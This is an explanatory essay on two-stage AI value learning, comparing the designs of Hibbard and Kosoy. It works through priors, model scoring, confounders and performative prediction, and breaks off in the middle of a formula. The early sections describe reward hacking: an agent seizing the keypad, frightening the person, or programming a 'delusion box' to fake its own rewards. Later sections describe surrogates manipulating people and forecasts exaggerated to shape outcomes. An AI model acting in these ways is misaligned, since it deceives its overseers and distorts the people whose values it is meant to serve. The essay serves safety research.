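# Two-stage value learning: modelling the world first, then the humans in it

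## The problem the two-stage design is meant to solve

Two-stage value learning is a way to design powerful AI systems that act on human values. A first-stage learner builds a model of the world from observations and pursues no goal in that world. A second-stage agent then searches the model for humans, works out what they prefer, and turns those preferences into a utility function, which gives every possible course of events a number, higher for better. The agent chooses its actions to make that number as large as it can. Bill Hibbard proposed a design of this kind in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposed a related one in 2022 and has since renamed it twice.

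Both designs are specifications on paper of what a machine should compute, and they leave open how a real computer could approximate it. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, called his agent finitely but not practically computable, and Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, described hers as "currently informal".

### An agent in an unknown world

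Suppose a room contains a person, a thermostat, a stone and a machine. The machine has a camera, a screen on which it can print characters, and a motor that opens and shuts the window. The thermostat switches a heater on when the air falls below 19 degrees. The person likes the room at about 21 degrees, dislikes draughts, and can read the screen. The stone lies on the floor and warms and cools with the air.

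From the machine's side, none of this comes labelled. At each time step it sends out an action, a, from a finite set (a character for the screen and a setting for the window) and receives an observation, o, also from a finite set (one camera frame). The record of everything sent and received up to time t is the interaction history:

h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

In this framework, a hypothesis about the world is an environment program, q, which takes the machine's actions as input and outputs observations. A program fits the history if, given the actions the machine took, it outputs exactly the frames the camera recorded. Very many programs fit any history. One might simulate air, a heater, light and a human body, while another might just replay a stored table of the frames so far and then output darkness. Both programs reproduce the past frames but predict different next ones, so the machine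 needs a way to weigh them.

The usual choice in this literature is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. It gives a program of length |q| bits the weight 2^(−|q|), so that a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and every further bit halves the weight. (The programming language has to be one in which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) The probability of a history is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

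ρ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over every q that fits h

To predict the next frame, the machine drops every program that has already made a wrong prediction and combines the predictions of the rest by weight. The stored table grows with every frame, while the simulation of the room need not, so over a long history the table loses nearly all its influence.

This much only predicts. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that he set out at length in a 2005 book, adds choice. In Hibbard's notation, two formulas that refer to each other define how good a situation is:

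v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The first line defines the value of a history as its current utility, u(h), plus the value of the best available next action, multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1 because that value lies in the future. The second defines the value of an action as the average value over the observations that might follow it, weighted by their probability under the prior. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha). AIXI is a reinforcement learner, so each observation includes a numerical reward r, and u(h) is the latest reward. Hutter showed that such an agent maximises the expected value of its future. No computer can carry out the calculation in finite time, so AIXI serves as a description of what unlimited intelligence would do with a given goal.

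### Why reward is a poor stand-in for human values

Suppose the person in the room holds a keypad and enters a number between 0 and 1 at every step, where 1 means perfectly comfortable. The machine receives the number along with the camera frame. It can raise the number by keeping the air at 21 degrees, by frightening the person, or by getting hold of the keypad. Comfort does not appear in AIXI's formulas, so nothing in them distinguishes these methods. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that reinforcement learners in general will rearrange their environment to collect reward, whether or not that accomplishes what their designers intended.

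The agent's shortest route to reward leaves out the person altogether. Ring and Orseau modelled this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts. One goes out to the world, and the other is a small program that the box runs on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace whatever comes in with a reward of 1, for ever.

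The agent will use the box if it is sure enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, since with probability P it yields the full reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent gets full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore worth more whenever P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box will delude itself by the time it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists. For an agent that expects 0.9, the threshold is about 91 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

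The problem extends beyond agents that maximize reward. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent built to reach a goal will also use the box if the goal is a condition on its observations, feeding itself the shortest string of observations that meets the condition. They argued that an agent built to predict its inputs correctly will use the box too, because the box can make those inputs trivially predictable. Of the four kinds of agent they examined, only the kind that sought knowledge of its environment had a reason to leave the box alone, since forged observations teach it nothing about that environment.

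Dewey's own remedy, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), was to stop handing the agent a fixed measure of success. As *Value Learning*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, quotes him, the designers instead supply "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, given a particular interaction history. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains how the agent then chooses. It runs through every possible future history and weighs each one twice, by how likely the action is to bring it about and by how probable each utility function would be if it came about:

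value of an action = Σ P(future | action) · Σ P(U | future) · U(future)

The outer sum runs over futures and the inner sum over utility functions U. In the room example, the pool of utility functions might include one that favours warm air and another that favours cool air. If the person puts on a jumper and moves towards the heater, the first function becomes more probable, and the machine shuts the window. The person's behaviour now counts as evidence about a goal, whereas previously the goal was the number on the keypad.

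Dewey's scheme leaves two things for someone to specify. The first is the rule for deciding which interaction histories are evidence for which utility functions, and that rule contains most of what we would ordinarily call knowing what people want. The second is the utility functions themselves, which still take an interaction history as input, even though the person's comfort is a fact about the room.

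### Utility defined on a model

Hibbard's step was to define utility on the agent's model of the world. Suppose that from a history h₀ a learner has arrived at a single environment program, q₀, the one that best explains the history when shorter programs start with an advantage. Hibbard's program, unlike AIXI's, has finite memory and may involve chance. It has internal states: in the case of the room, variables that stand for the air temperature, the position of the window, the condition of the person. A given run of actions and observations, h′, usually leaves open which internal states the program went through. Let z′ be one history of internal states compatible with h′, and let u₀(h′, z′) be the utility of that course of events. The utility of h′ is then the average over all the compatible state histories, which is equation 8 in Hibbard's paper:

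u(h′) = Σ P(z′ | h′, q₀) · u₀(h′, z′)

Suppose a warm person is worth 0.9 and a cold one 0.2. With a clear view, the machine can see the person shivering and respond by shutting the window, and by the end of the hour the model assigns 0.9 probability to the state histories in which the person is warm. The utility is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Now suppose the machine slides a photograph of a contented person in front of its lens. A utility function defined on camera frames would score this as a complete success. The model-based function uses h′, which includes the action of placing the photograph, so the model's states now include a covered lens and a person whose condition the machine can no longer see or respond to. If warm and cold have become equally likely, the utility falls to 0.55.

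Including actions prevents self-delusion here. Hibbard traces the problem to utility functions that depend only on observations, which give an agent no way to account for what it loses by blinding itself. An agent with a model-based utility function gains by sharpening the probabilities in equation 8, so it has to keep observing. This holds for a world with chance in it; in a fully deterministic world, an agent that has learned the model can predict the state without looking again. Hibbard's separate 2012 paper, *Model-Based Utility Functions*, works through examples of agents that avoid self-delusion for this reason.

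In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that a model-based utility function requires an accurate model. He adds that an agent with a bad model will face more ordinary problems than self-delusion anyway. For example, someone who mistakes the pistol on the table for a hair dryer may be shot while trying to dry their hair. But even an accurate model of the room does not determine what u₀ should be, and the values 0.9 and 0.2 above were assumed without justification.

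### The circle, and how the split is meant to break it

One could try to write u₀ down. Hibbard sets this aside because Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm surveyed the psychological literature and concluded that people cannot accurately state their own values. An error in the statement might give a powerful machine a motive to do harm. Hibbard compares the problem to machine translation, where statistical methods trained on large samples of real language had done better than rules written by expert linguists. Perhaps a machine could learn human values statistically too, from large amounts of human behaviour and conversation.

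Only a powerful AI could learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already has those values. Designers therefore seem to need the AI to get the values and the values to build the AI safely, which Hibbard calls a chicken-and-egg problem.

The solution is to separate two abilities that the word "powerful" covers, the power to predict and the power to act. Learning what people value takes power to predict, because the learner has to find, among a vast number of programs, one that accounts for what people do and say. Ignorance of human values is dangerous in a system with power to act, which looks ahead to the consequences of its actions and picks the actions that score best. AIXI has both abilities, the first in the prior ρ and the second in the maximisation over actions, but a designer doesn't have to combine them. Hibbard's first-stage learner has only the first ability.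 It consists of the rule for selecting the most probable program, and its only output is that program. It has no utility function over futures and doesn't forecast the effects of its output.

The second-stage agent is a full agent, with a utility function and the power to act on it. It starts work only once there is a model of the world and the humans in it, so it can compute its utility function from the modelled humans before it does anything else. In Hibbard's later summary, the second agent "takes over from the first stage agent" only after the first has learned a model of each person's preferences. If the plan works, no system ever pursues goals in the world without having human values to pursue.

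### From the model to an action

In the room, the learner first watches through the camera and arrives at a program that reproduces what it has seen. Parts of that program correspond to the person, the thermostat, the stone and the machine itself, but none of them is labelled. The learner then has to find the agents among them, the things whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. This test should pick out the person and exclude the stone, but the thermostat is a harder case because it does keep the air above 19 degrees. Before it touches the window, the learner also has to choose whose goals to serve and derive a utility function from the part of the model that corresponds to the person. That function ought to favour 21 degrees and no draughts.

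Hibbard and Kosoy fill in these steps very differently. Hibbard has the designers list the people alive when the second-stage agent is created. The agent then queries the model of each listed person for ratings of possible futures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one. His paper won a prize from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for the best safety paper at the AGI-12 conference and, by his own account, "has since been largely forgotten". He returned to it in 2019 because Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* had proposed similar principles, among them that a machine should begin uncertain of human preferences and learn them from human behaviour.

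Kosoy's protocol, which uses neither a list nor questions, takes a hypothesis about the universe and works out mathematically which programs are running in it. It gives each program an agency score, which measures how well its behaviour fits the pursuit of a simple goal. It identifies the user, the one person the AI is to serve, as whoever has the tightest causal loop with the machine, in which the user reads what the machine prints and the machine observes what the user does. (Extending the method to groups, Kosoy writes, "is left as an exercise to the reader".) The protocol then infers the user's goals from the program it has identified as the user.

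Hibbard and Kosoy also separate the two stages differently. Hibbard separates them in time, with one system finishing before the other starts. In Kosoy's protocol, the AI prints to its screen from early on, and the separation is a logical one between its hypotheses about the world and the calculation that turns each hypothesis into a goal. The AI repeats the search for agents and for the user inside every hypothesis it takes seriously, including any false ones that might have a forged agent in the user's place.

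In 2022 Kosoy called the protocol PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. In that version, the AI was to look for its humans among its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by behaving differently. By 2023 the protocol was called Physicalist Superimitation. Kosoy defines superimitation as taking one agent's behaviour and producing behaviour that pursues the same goals significantly better. "Physicalist" referred to the protocol's underlying theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which describes a universe without giving the observer a special place in it. Kosoy writes in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that PreDCA "critically depends" on that theory.

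In undated notes later added to the 2023 article, Kosoy renames the protocol Computational Superimitation (COSI) and the theory Formal Computational Realism. The older theory could represent only values that met a strange mathematical constraint, and the notes report a "seemingly satisfactory solution" to this problem. Kosoy hopes that COSI or some descendant of it will one day be the basis for a superintelligent AI, after much more theoretical work and trials on scaled-down models.

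## Learning a model of the environment from observation

The first-stage learner must choose an environment program that accounts for the interaction history. No computer can finish AIXI's sum over programs, because some programs run forever without producing their next output and no general method can identify which ones. Hibbard avoids this problem by limiting the learner to finite stochastic programs. These programs have fixed memory, so a computer can always determine whether they will halt. They also draw random numbers, which lets them assign a probability to each possible observation.

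### Scoring a program

The learner needs P(h | q), the probability that program q would output the recorded observations in response to the recorded actions. For example, a program might output 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the machine does. If the recorded observations are 1, 0, 1, then P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

Programs with internal states take more work, because several sequences of states may lead to the same observations. Hibbard (2015) gives an example with two states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Two sequences of states could have produced the record 1, 0, 1, one with probability 0.024 and the other with probability 0.2, so P(h | q) is their sum, 0.224. The second sequence accounts for 0.2/0.224 of that, or about 89 per cent. The sequences differ only in the state after the first step, so if one state stood for a cold person and the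 other for a warm one, the model would assign a probability of about 89 per cent to the person being in the second sequence's state at that moment. The model-based utility function uses this kind of probability, written P(z′ | h′, q₀) in equation 8.

Fit alone would favour programs that memorise the record, so each program q also gets a prior weight of 4^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits. The universal prior uses 2 instead of 4, but it requires a language in which no program is the beginning of another. Hibbard's 2012 paper allows any string of bits as a program. There are 2^n strings of length n, so weights of 2^(−n) would give every length a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Weights of 4^(−n) give length n a total weight of 2^(−n), and these totals add up to 1.

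Bayes' theorem says that the probability of a program given the history is P(h₀ | q) times the prior, divided by P(h₀). The divisor is the same for every program, so the learner can ignore it:

q₀ = the program q that maximises P(h₀ | q) · 4^(−|q|)

Suppose the machine in the room asks the person once an hour whether they are comfortable, and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. After 20 hours it has 16 ones and 4 zeros. One candidate program is 6 bits long and tosses a fair coin. Another is 9 bits long and outputs 1 with probability 0.8. (Real programs would be longer.) Taking base-2 logarithms turns the products into sums, and each program's score is log₂ P(h₀ | q) − 2|q|. Each answer lowers the fair coin's score by 1 bit. A one lowers the biased coin's score by 0.32 bits and a zero lowers it by 2.32, for a total of 14.4 bits over the 20 answers.

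| Answers | Fair coin (6 bits) | 80 per cent ones (9 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ones, 4 zeros | −12 − 20 = −32 | −18 − 14.4 = −32.4 |
| 32 ones, 8 zeros | −12 − 40 = −52 | −18 − 28.9 = −46.9 |

If four in five answers are yes, the fair coin still gives a slightly shorter total description after 20 answers, but the biased coin gives a much shorter one after 40. The biased coin takes 6 more bits to describe, but its better fit saves about 0.28 bits per answer, so it takes the lead at around the 22nd answer. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) states the general condition for biased coins, which is that the advantage in fit grows in proportion to the number of observations while the difference in length stays fixed.

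### Why the best program is computable, and why that is of little practical help

Proposition 1 in Hibbard's 2012 paper shows that the search for the best program ends, even though there are infinitely many programs. A program that stores the recorded observations in a table and outputs them in order reproduces the history with certainty. If this program is n bits long, the probability of the history given the program, times the program's prior, is 1 × 4^(−n). The best program must score at least as high. A program longer than n bits can't, because its prior is below 4^(−n) and no probability exceeds 1. That leaves only programs of n bits or fewer. There are finitely many of them, and each has finite memory, so a computer can score them all and keep the best.

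The table rarely has the best score. For the 20 answers, it needs 20 bits of data plus some instructions, say 25 bits in all, which gives it a score of −50, far below the scores of both coins. The proof uses the table to determine where the search can stop.

But the search would have to cover a huge number of programs to reach that stopping point. There are about 67 million programs of up to 25 bits, and each further yes-or-no answer makes the table one bit longer and doubles that number. By 400 answers, the search would cover more than 10^120 programs. In his book, Hibbard cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits. The machine in this example receives only one bit an hour, whereas a single camera frame contains far more than 400 bits. Hibbard says that the search time grows exponentially with the length of the history and that the procedure isn't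 practical.

Propositions like this one let researchers prove things about a design, and find faults in it, without running it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare such work to the study of spaceflight before Sputnik, when scientists worked out what physical law allowed before anyone could build a spacecraft. They exclude the original AIXI from this kind of study because it is uncomputable, but include its finitely computable variants.

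Among other changes to the learner, the book switches to a language in which no program is the beginning of another, so the prior can return to 2^(−|q|). This halves the penalty for length. If the two coin programs kept their lengths, the biased coin would already be ahead after 20 answers, by −23.4 to −26, having taken the lead at about the 11th.

Hibbard also chooses programs in an ordinary procedural language, with fixed arrays, no recursion, and loops whose number of repetitions is set in advance. The 2012 paper had also allowed Markov decision processes, which are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Such a process with n bits of memory needs 2^n states, and a rule that applies in many situations has to be repeated for each one, whereas a procedural program can state it once in a function. Hibbard therefore describes the search for shorter programs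 as the agent's way of learning scientific laws.

For learners that can only approximate the search, he suggests building functions for known physical, biological and social processes into the programming language. Calling such a function adds to a program's length, but its definition doesn't, so the search favours programs that use it.

### Who acts while the learner watches

An environment program takes actions as input, so the history has to contain some. If the four noes in the first 20 answers came exactly when the window was open, a program that outputs 0 when the window is open and 1 when it is shut would get every answer right. If that program were 12 bits long, it would score −24 under the 2012 prior, higher than both coins. But if nobody had ever opened the window and the person had said yes every time, the best program would probably always output 1, and so would predict that the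 person is comfortable even with the window open in a gale.

The whole design depends on the first-stage learner not acting, so Hibbard has surrogate agents act instead. These are a large number of separate AI systems of about human ability. They communicate with people visually and in ordinary language, and the history records what they do as the actions. The learner observes the people, their dealings with the surrogates, and the physical objects around them for as long as its designers choose, then reports its model. Hibbard offers a proof that the learner will do nothing else. The next section examines that proof and the dangers of the surrogates.

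In the book, each surrogate deals with only one person and has no contact with the others. Hibbard separates them because he thinks a system that knows only one person can't build a model of society, which he regards as the source of a powerful AI's ability to manipulate people. The learner observes everyone, so it ends up with the model of society, but it doesn't act.

The surrogates' conversations also show how each person responds to questions, which is useful because the second-stage agent will later question the modelled humans through the same channels. *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, another of Hibbard's 2012 papers, reuses the learner and its surrogates to test proposed AI designs, with the learned model serving as a simulated world. The designers watch the simulated people through the same channels the learner used to observe the real ones.

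Hibbard doesn't say what the surrogates should talk about, which matters because the second-stage agent will ask modelled humans to rate whole futures. If the surrogates have only asked about the weather and shopping, the model will have to extrapolate its answers from very different conversations.

### One program or a weighted mixture

After 20 answers, the fair coin leads by less than half a bit. Considering only these two coins, the fair coin has a probability of about 58 per cent and the biased coin 42 per cent. Hibbard's learner keeps only the fair coin, so it gives the next yes a probability of 0.5. A learner that weighted both coins by their probabilities would give it 0.63. By 40 answers, the biased coin has 97 per cent of the weight and the two methods give nearly the same probability, 0.80 for Hibbard's learner and 0.79 for the weighted one.

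Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, compared the total expected squared error of the mixture and the single best hypothesis over an infinite run of predictions, for any countable set of hypotheses that includes the true one. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the mixture's total error is at most ln(1/w), while the bound for the single best hypothesis is on the order of 1/w. The 9-bit coin program has a weight of 4^(−9), or 1/262,144, so the bound is about 12.5 for the mixture and in the hundreds of thousands for the single program. Both totals are finite, so both methods converge on the truth, but the single program may take exponentially longer.

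These are worst cases. Poland and Hutter showed in 2006 that the gap can be this wide even when every hypothesis is a biased coin, but also that mild conditions on the prior bring the single program's total close to the mixture's. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* compares the mixture to a very large, even infinite, weighted committee, which learns quickly but takes a lot of computing to consult. Hibbard includes the mixture in his book as an alternative and notes that the infinite sum isn't finitely computable, although a computer can approximate it to any accuracy.

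For value learning, the choice also determines how many versions of each person the second stage receives. Two programs may predict the same answers for a long time, even though one contains a person who says yes because they are comfortable and the other contains a person who says yes to be polite. Hibbard's learner outputs a single program, with one version of each person. If the first stage outputs a mixture instead, the second stage must find the person in each program and combine two utility functions that may have no common scale. Kosoy's protocol does this extra work.

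The simpler method has a drawback that Hibbard seems to overlook. Looking back in 2019, he agreed with Stuart Russell that a machine should always leave some probability on every logically possible preference, and wrote that his own agent does this "using Bayesian logic". The learner uses Bayes' theorem to rank the programs but keeps only the highest-ranked one, so doubt about what people want remains only as randomness inside that program. Other possibilities, such as the polite person, are dropped, at least until the agent learns a new model from a longer history and a different program ranks highest.

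Even unlimited data wouldn't guarantee that the learner finds the true program. Hibbard points out that the learner will never choose the true program if a shorter one gives every history the same probability. This does no harm to prediction, but it could be a serious problem for a second stage that has to look for people inside the program.

### Predicting a person without containing one

The window program gets all 20 answers right, but like the two coin programs, it contains nothing like a person. It would predict that the person is uncomfortable with the window open on a stifling afternoon, when they would actually be glad of the air, and it can't predict whether they would like to move to another city.

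In Hibbard's second stage, the agent questions the modelled human, who has to respond as the real person would to questions that nobody has ever asked that person. The agent also uses the model's internal states to calculate probabilities, but no one has to understand how those states produce the person's answers. Hibbard counts this as an advantage, since "Humans do not know how to do that task." Kosoy's protocol analyses the program that it identifies as the user, so the model has to contain the person's own computation, or one close enough to reveal the same goals.

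A table listing what a person would say next after every possible conversation would meet Hibbard's requirement but fail Kosoy's. Its answers would be indistinguishable from the person's, but a search for the computation behind them would find only a list. The prior makes such a table extremely improbable because, with 1,000 possible questions and conversations of ten questions, it would need 10^30 entries. The more likely danger is a short program, like the window rule, that uses a shortcut to fit everything seen so far.

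Experiments in a much simpler setting provide evidence of this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force at points along an orbit. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions was nonsense. When they repeated this on different samples of solar systems, they got different nonsensical laws. Similarly, models trained on the board game Othello tracked which moves were legal better than they tracked the board.

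Force here is like a person's preferences. It causes the observed behaviour but is not itself observed, and a learner can predict the behaviour well without representing it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to design choices. The original model received each coordinate as a label for one of 7,000 bins, with nothing to indicate which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces, as Newton had. So models trained to predict the same motion can learn quite different representations of it, depending on how many past positions they are given.

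These networks don't carry out Hibbard's search, and a learner that does may do better than the orbit results suggest. Newton's law is short and covers every solar system, so a search for short programs ought to favour it over a patchwork of rules. But people can only build approximations of such a learner, and Hibbard names deep learning as one way to make them. His built-in functions would steer the learner much as Liu and colleagues' design changes did.

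People are also harder to model than planets, because a faithful model of a person is long. Under the 2012 prior, a program that models someone's mind and is a million bits longer than a shortcut ranks above the shortcut only if it predicts the history better by more than two million bits. A few months of small talk might not provide enough data for that. Conversations with many people on many subjects would help, because the shortcuts would start to fail. The code common to all human minds would also need to appear only once in the program, however many people it models.

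To save computation, however, Hibbard proposes splitting the model into modules, so that the agent's dialogue with a modelled human might use a model "restricted to communication with that individual". Because such a module only has to reproduce one person's side of a conversation, a shortcut could be mistaken for a model of the person.

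## What goes wrong if the learner affects the world during the first stage

If the model uses a shortcut to represent a person, that shortcut does harm only when somebody uses the model. The learner could also do harm earlier, while it is gathering data or computing. Hibbard offers a proof that his learner won't, but it holds only under conditions that would be hard to maintain in a real project.

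### Hibbard's proof

According to Proposition 2, the first-stage learner will report its model accurately and will take no other action as a means to an end. The proof starts from the fact that the learner consists only of the rule for selecting the program q with the highest P(h₀ | q) · 4^(−|q|).

One can still describe the learner as a very limited agent, whose utility is that score and whose one action is to report the winning program. But the score depends only on q and on the history h₀, which was complete before the search began. The report can't change that history, so the learner can reach the highest score only by finding the program that has it. The history may well contain enough information to work out what people plan to do with the model, but the learner makes no forecasts, so the effects of its report don't influence which program it reports. Hibbard admits that this "may seem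 obvious" but thinks it worth proving because unintended behaviour is so subtle.

The argument is sound for a single exact search over a finished record, but designers would probably want more than one report. If they found that the first model predicted people's answers badly and collected more data, the second history would contain people's reactions to the first report. Hibbard's second-stage agent uses the same selection rule and relearns its model periodically, "perhaps at every time step", from a history that includes its own actions. Proposition 2 doesn't cover that agent, and Hibbard says he has no proof that it avoids all unintended behaviour.

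The history must also stay closed while the search runs. A learner that leaves the camera on while updating its model breaks this condition if anything it does shows up in the frames.

The learner itself makes no forecasts, but the programs it scores do. A program that reproduces the person's conversation may include a model of the designers and their plans. An exact search only ranks such programs by how well they fit the past. Nobody has proved anything similar about what happens inside a neural network trained to approximate the search.

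### Why watching is not enough

A learner that only watches, with nobody acting on its behalf, would seem to be the safest. Suppose a hidden timer switches on a lamp and a second heater together for half of all hours. The room is warm in 90 per cent of those hours and in 20 per cent of the others. A learner that watches for a year will correctly find that the room is warm 90 per cent of the time when the lamp is on.

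Now the second-stage agent gets control of the lamp and wants to warm the person. Switching on the lamp has no effect on the timer, so the chance of a warm room stays at its overall average:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

The timer is a confounder, a hidden common cause that makes two things occur together. Researchers write the observed probability as P(warm | lamp on) = 0.9 and the probability after acting as P(warm | do(lamp on)) = 0.55.

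Watching for longer doesn't close the gap. Song and Cai (2026) proved in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that when a hidden factor influences both the recorded action and its apparent result, even the best possible predictor of the recorded data can have a fixed error in predicting what happens when an agent acts. In the lamp example, that predictor's expected squared error exceeds the lowest achievable by (0.9 − 0.55)², or about 0.12.

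Hibbard's score favours the wrong answer here. Suppose the record lists the lamp's state as an action, since the agent will later control it. Programs get credit for predicting observations, not actions, so a program gains nothing by using the timer to explain when the lamp comes on. The timer doesn't help predict the observations either, because the lamp's state already shows whether the heater is running. Including the timer only makes the program longer, so the search selects the shorter program, in which the lamp warms the room.

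Hibbard's surrogates, which act while the learner watches, can introduce the same error. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model built from records of the expert correctly predicts that the box the expert opens will contain the prize. If the model then picks a box itself, it still predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

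One remedy is to treat the system's own choice as an intervention, which carries no information about where the prize was. This requires knowing what causes what. The problem disappears if the record shows where the prize was, but it can arise whenever a surrogate acts on something the learner can't observe. For example, if the surrogate brings the person a blanket whenever it hears a cough, it will mislead a learner that can't hear coughs, because blankets will seem to make people ill.

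A model can make errors even when nothing is hidden from it, if the record it learns from is too narrow. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested world models trained on demonstrations of Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block into position. The demonstrator nearly always moves towards the block when far from it, so a model can predict the next frame while ignoring the action. The trained model did poorly on Avoid-T, which only requires steering around the block. Across the benchmark, changing the goal made prediction and planning worse, even when models received the exact state of the scene instead of images.

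### Exploring, and sending surrogates to explore

Somebody has to operate the lamp at times unrelated to the timer, for example by tossing a coin each hour to decide. Song and Cai give a bound on how many opportunities a system needs to detect every real causal link. If there are ten links, each opportunity has an even chance of leading to a trial, and the system has an even chance of noticing the effect in each trial, then about 22 opportunities per link give 95 per cent confidence of detecting all ten.

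Trying a lamp is harmless, but some experiments can do damage that can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner with no prior knowledge can't find out which is which without risking the second outcome.

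Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about agents guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any computable environment, whatever situation they start from. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless some course of action leads to near-perfect reward for ever, every event the agent could cause, including its own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently impossible for it to cause, so it ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Hibbard's learner seeks no reward, but the danger comes from exploration, which a learner also needs if it must predict the effects of every possible action in an unknown world.

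Caution alone doesn't solve the problem. In Plaut (2025), *Learning When Not to Learn*, the learner can always abstain for a safe reward of zero. An algorithm that always acts in the first round can suffer an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to begin acting.

Help from a mentor does allow safe learning. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, and can apply what it learns to similar situations, eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the agent's total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Reducing the bound on the average shortfall tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps when n = 1 and 10²² times as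 many when n = 10, and describing a person takes far more than ten numbers.

The learner could also experiment in a simulator, which would avoid affecting the real world. *OnlineWM* (2026) describes a training method that looks for actions whose effects a world model predicts badly, then corrects the model with further examples from a simulator. But the simulator must already get causes and effects right. No such simulator exists for people, and building one is the purpose of the first stage.

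Hibbard's surrogates explore in the real world, and he requires them to be safe without explaining how to make them so. The chicken-and-egg problem that the design was meant to solve therefore returns at human level. It seems right that one human-level surrogate, confined to one person, can do only limited damage and is easier for designers to test and correct. But Hibbard wants a great many of them, talking to every human the model covers.

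Making the surrogates safe also limits what the learner can find out. A safe surrogate won't choose at random whether to tell someone that their child has died. The record will contain no deliberate trials of such actions, so the model's predictions of their effects will be guesses. The second-stage agent considers all its available actions, including these, and its forecasts will be least reliable for the actions where accuracy matters most.

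The surrogates may also affect the people they talk to. Someone who spends years telling a surrogate what they want may come to want different things, or learn which answers keep the conversation pleasant. Hibbard concedes that his architecture is "intrusive and manipulative" and thinks any superhuman AI is likely to be so. He fixes each person's values as they stand at the end of h₀, which removes one incentive for the second-stage agent to alter them later, but those values include any changes the surrogates have already caused.

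### When reports change later data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their example of a biased coin carries over to the room. Suppose the person reports being comfortable on 70 per cent of mild days. The machine then begins to display a forecast each morning, and the person is suggestible. Each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50 raises the chance of a yes by a quarter of a point:

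actual rate = 0.7 + 0.25 × (forecast − 0.5)

The machine first displays 0.70, the rate it learned before it displayed anything, and the actual rate rises to 0.75. The machine relearns from the new data and displays 0.75, which raises the rate to about 0.763. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the actual rate both settle at about 0.767. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, and they proved that retraining reaches one if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the measure of error is well behaved.

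The learner did not try to influence the person in any round. But a second-stage agent that inferred the person's values from the later data would conclude that mild days provided comfort that actually came from the screen.

A machine selected for the accuracy of its forecasts after they take effect would behave differently:

| Forecast | Actual rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.190 |
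| 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.170 |

A forecast of 0.90 gives the lowest error, even though it is ten points too high, because the exaggeration makes the person's answers more uniform and so easier to predict.

Some situations have several forecasts that would come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes:

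p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

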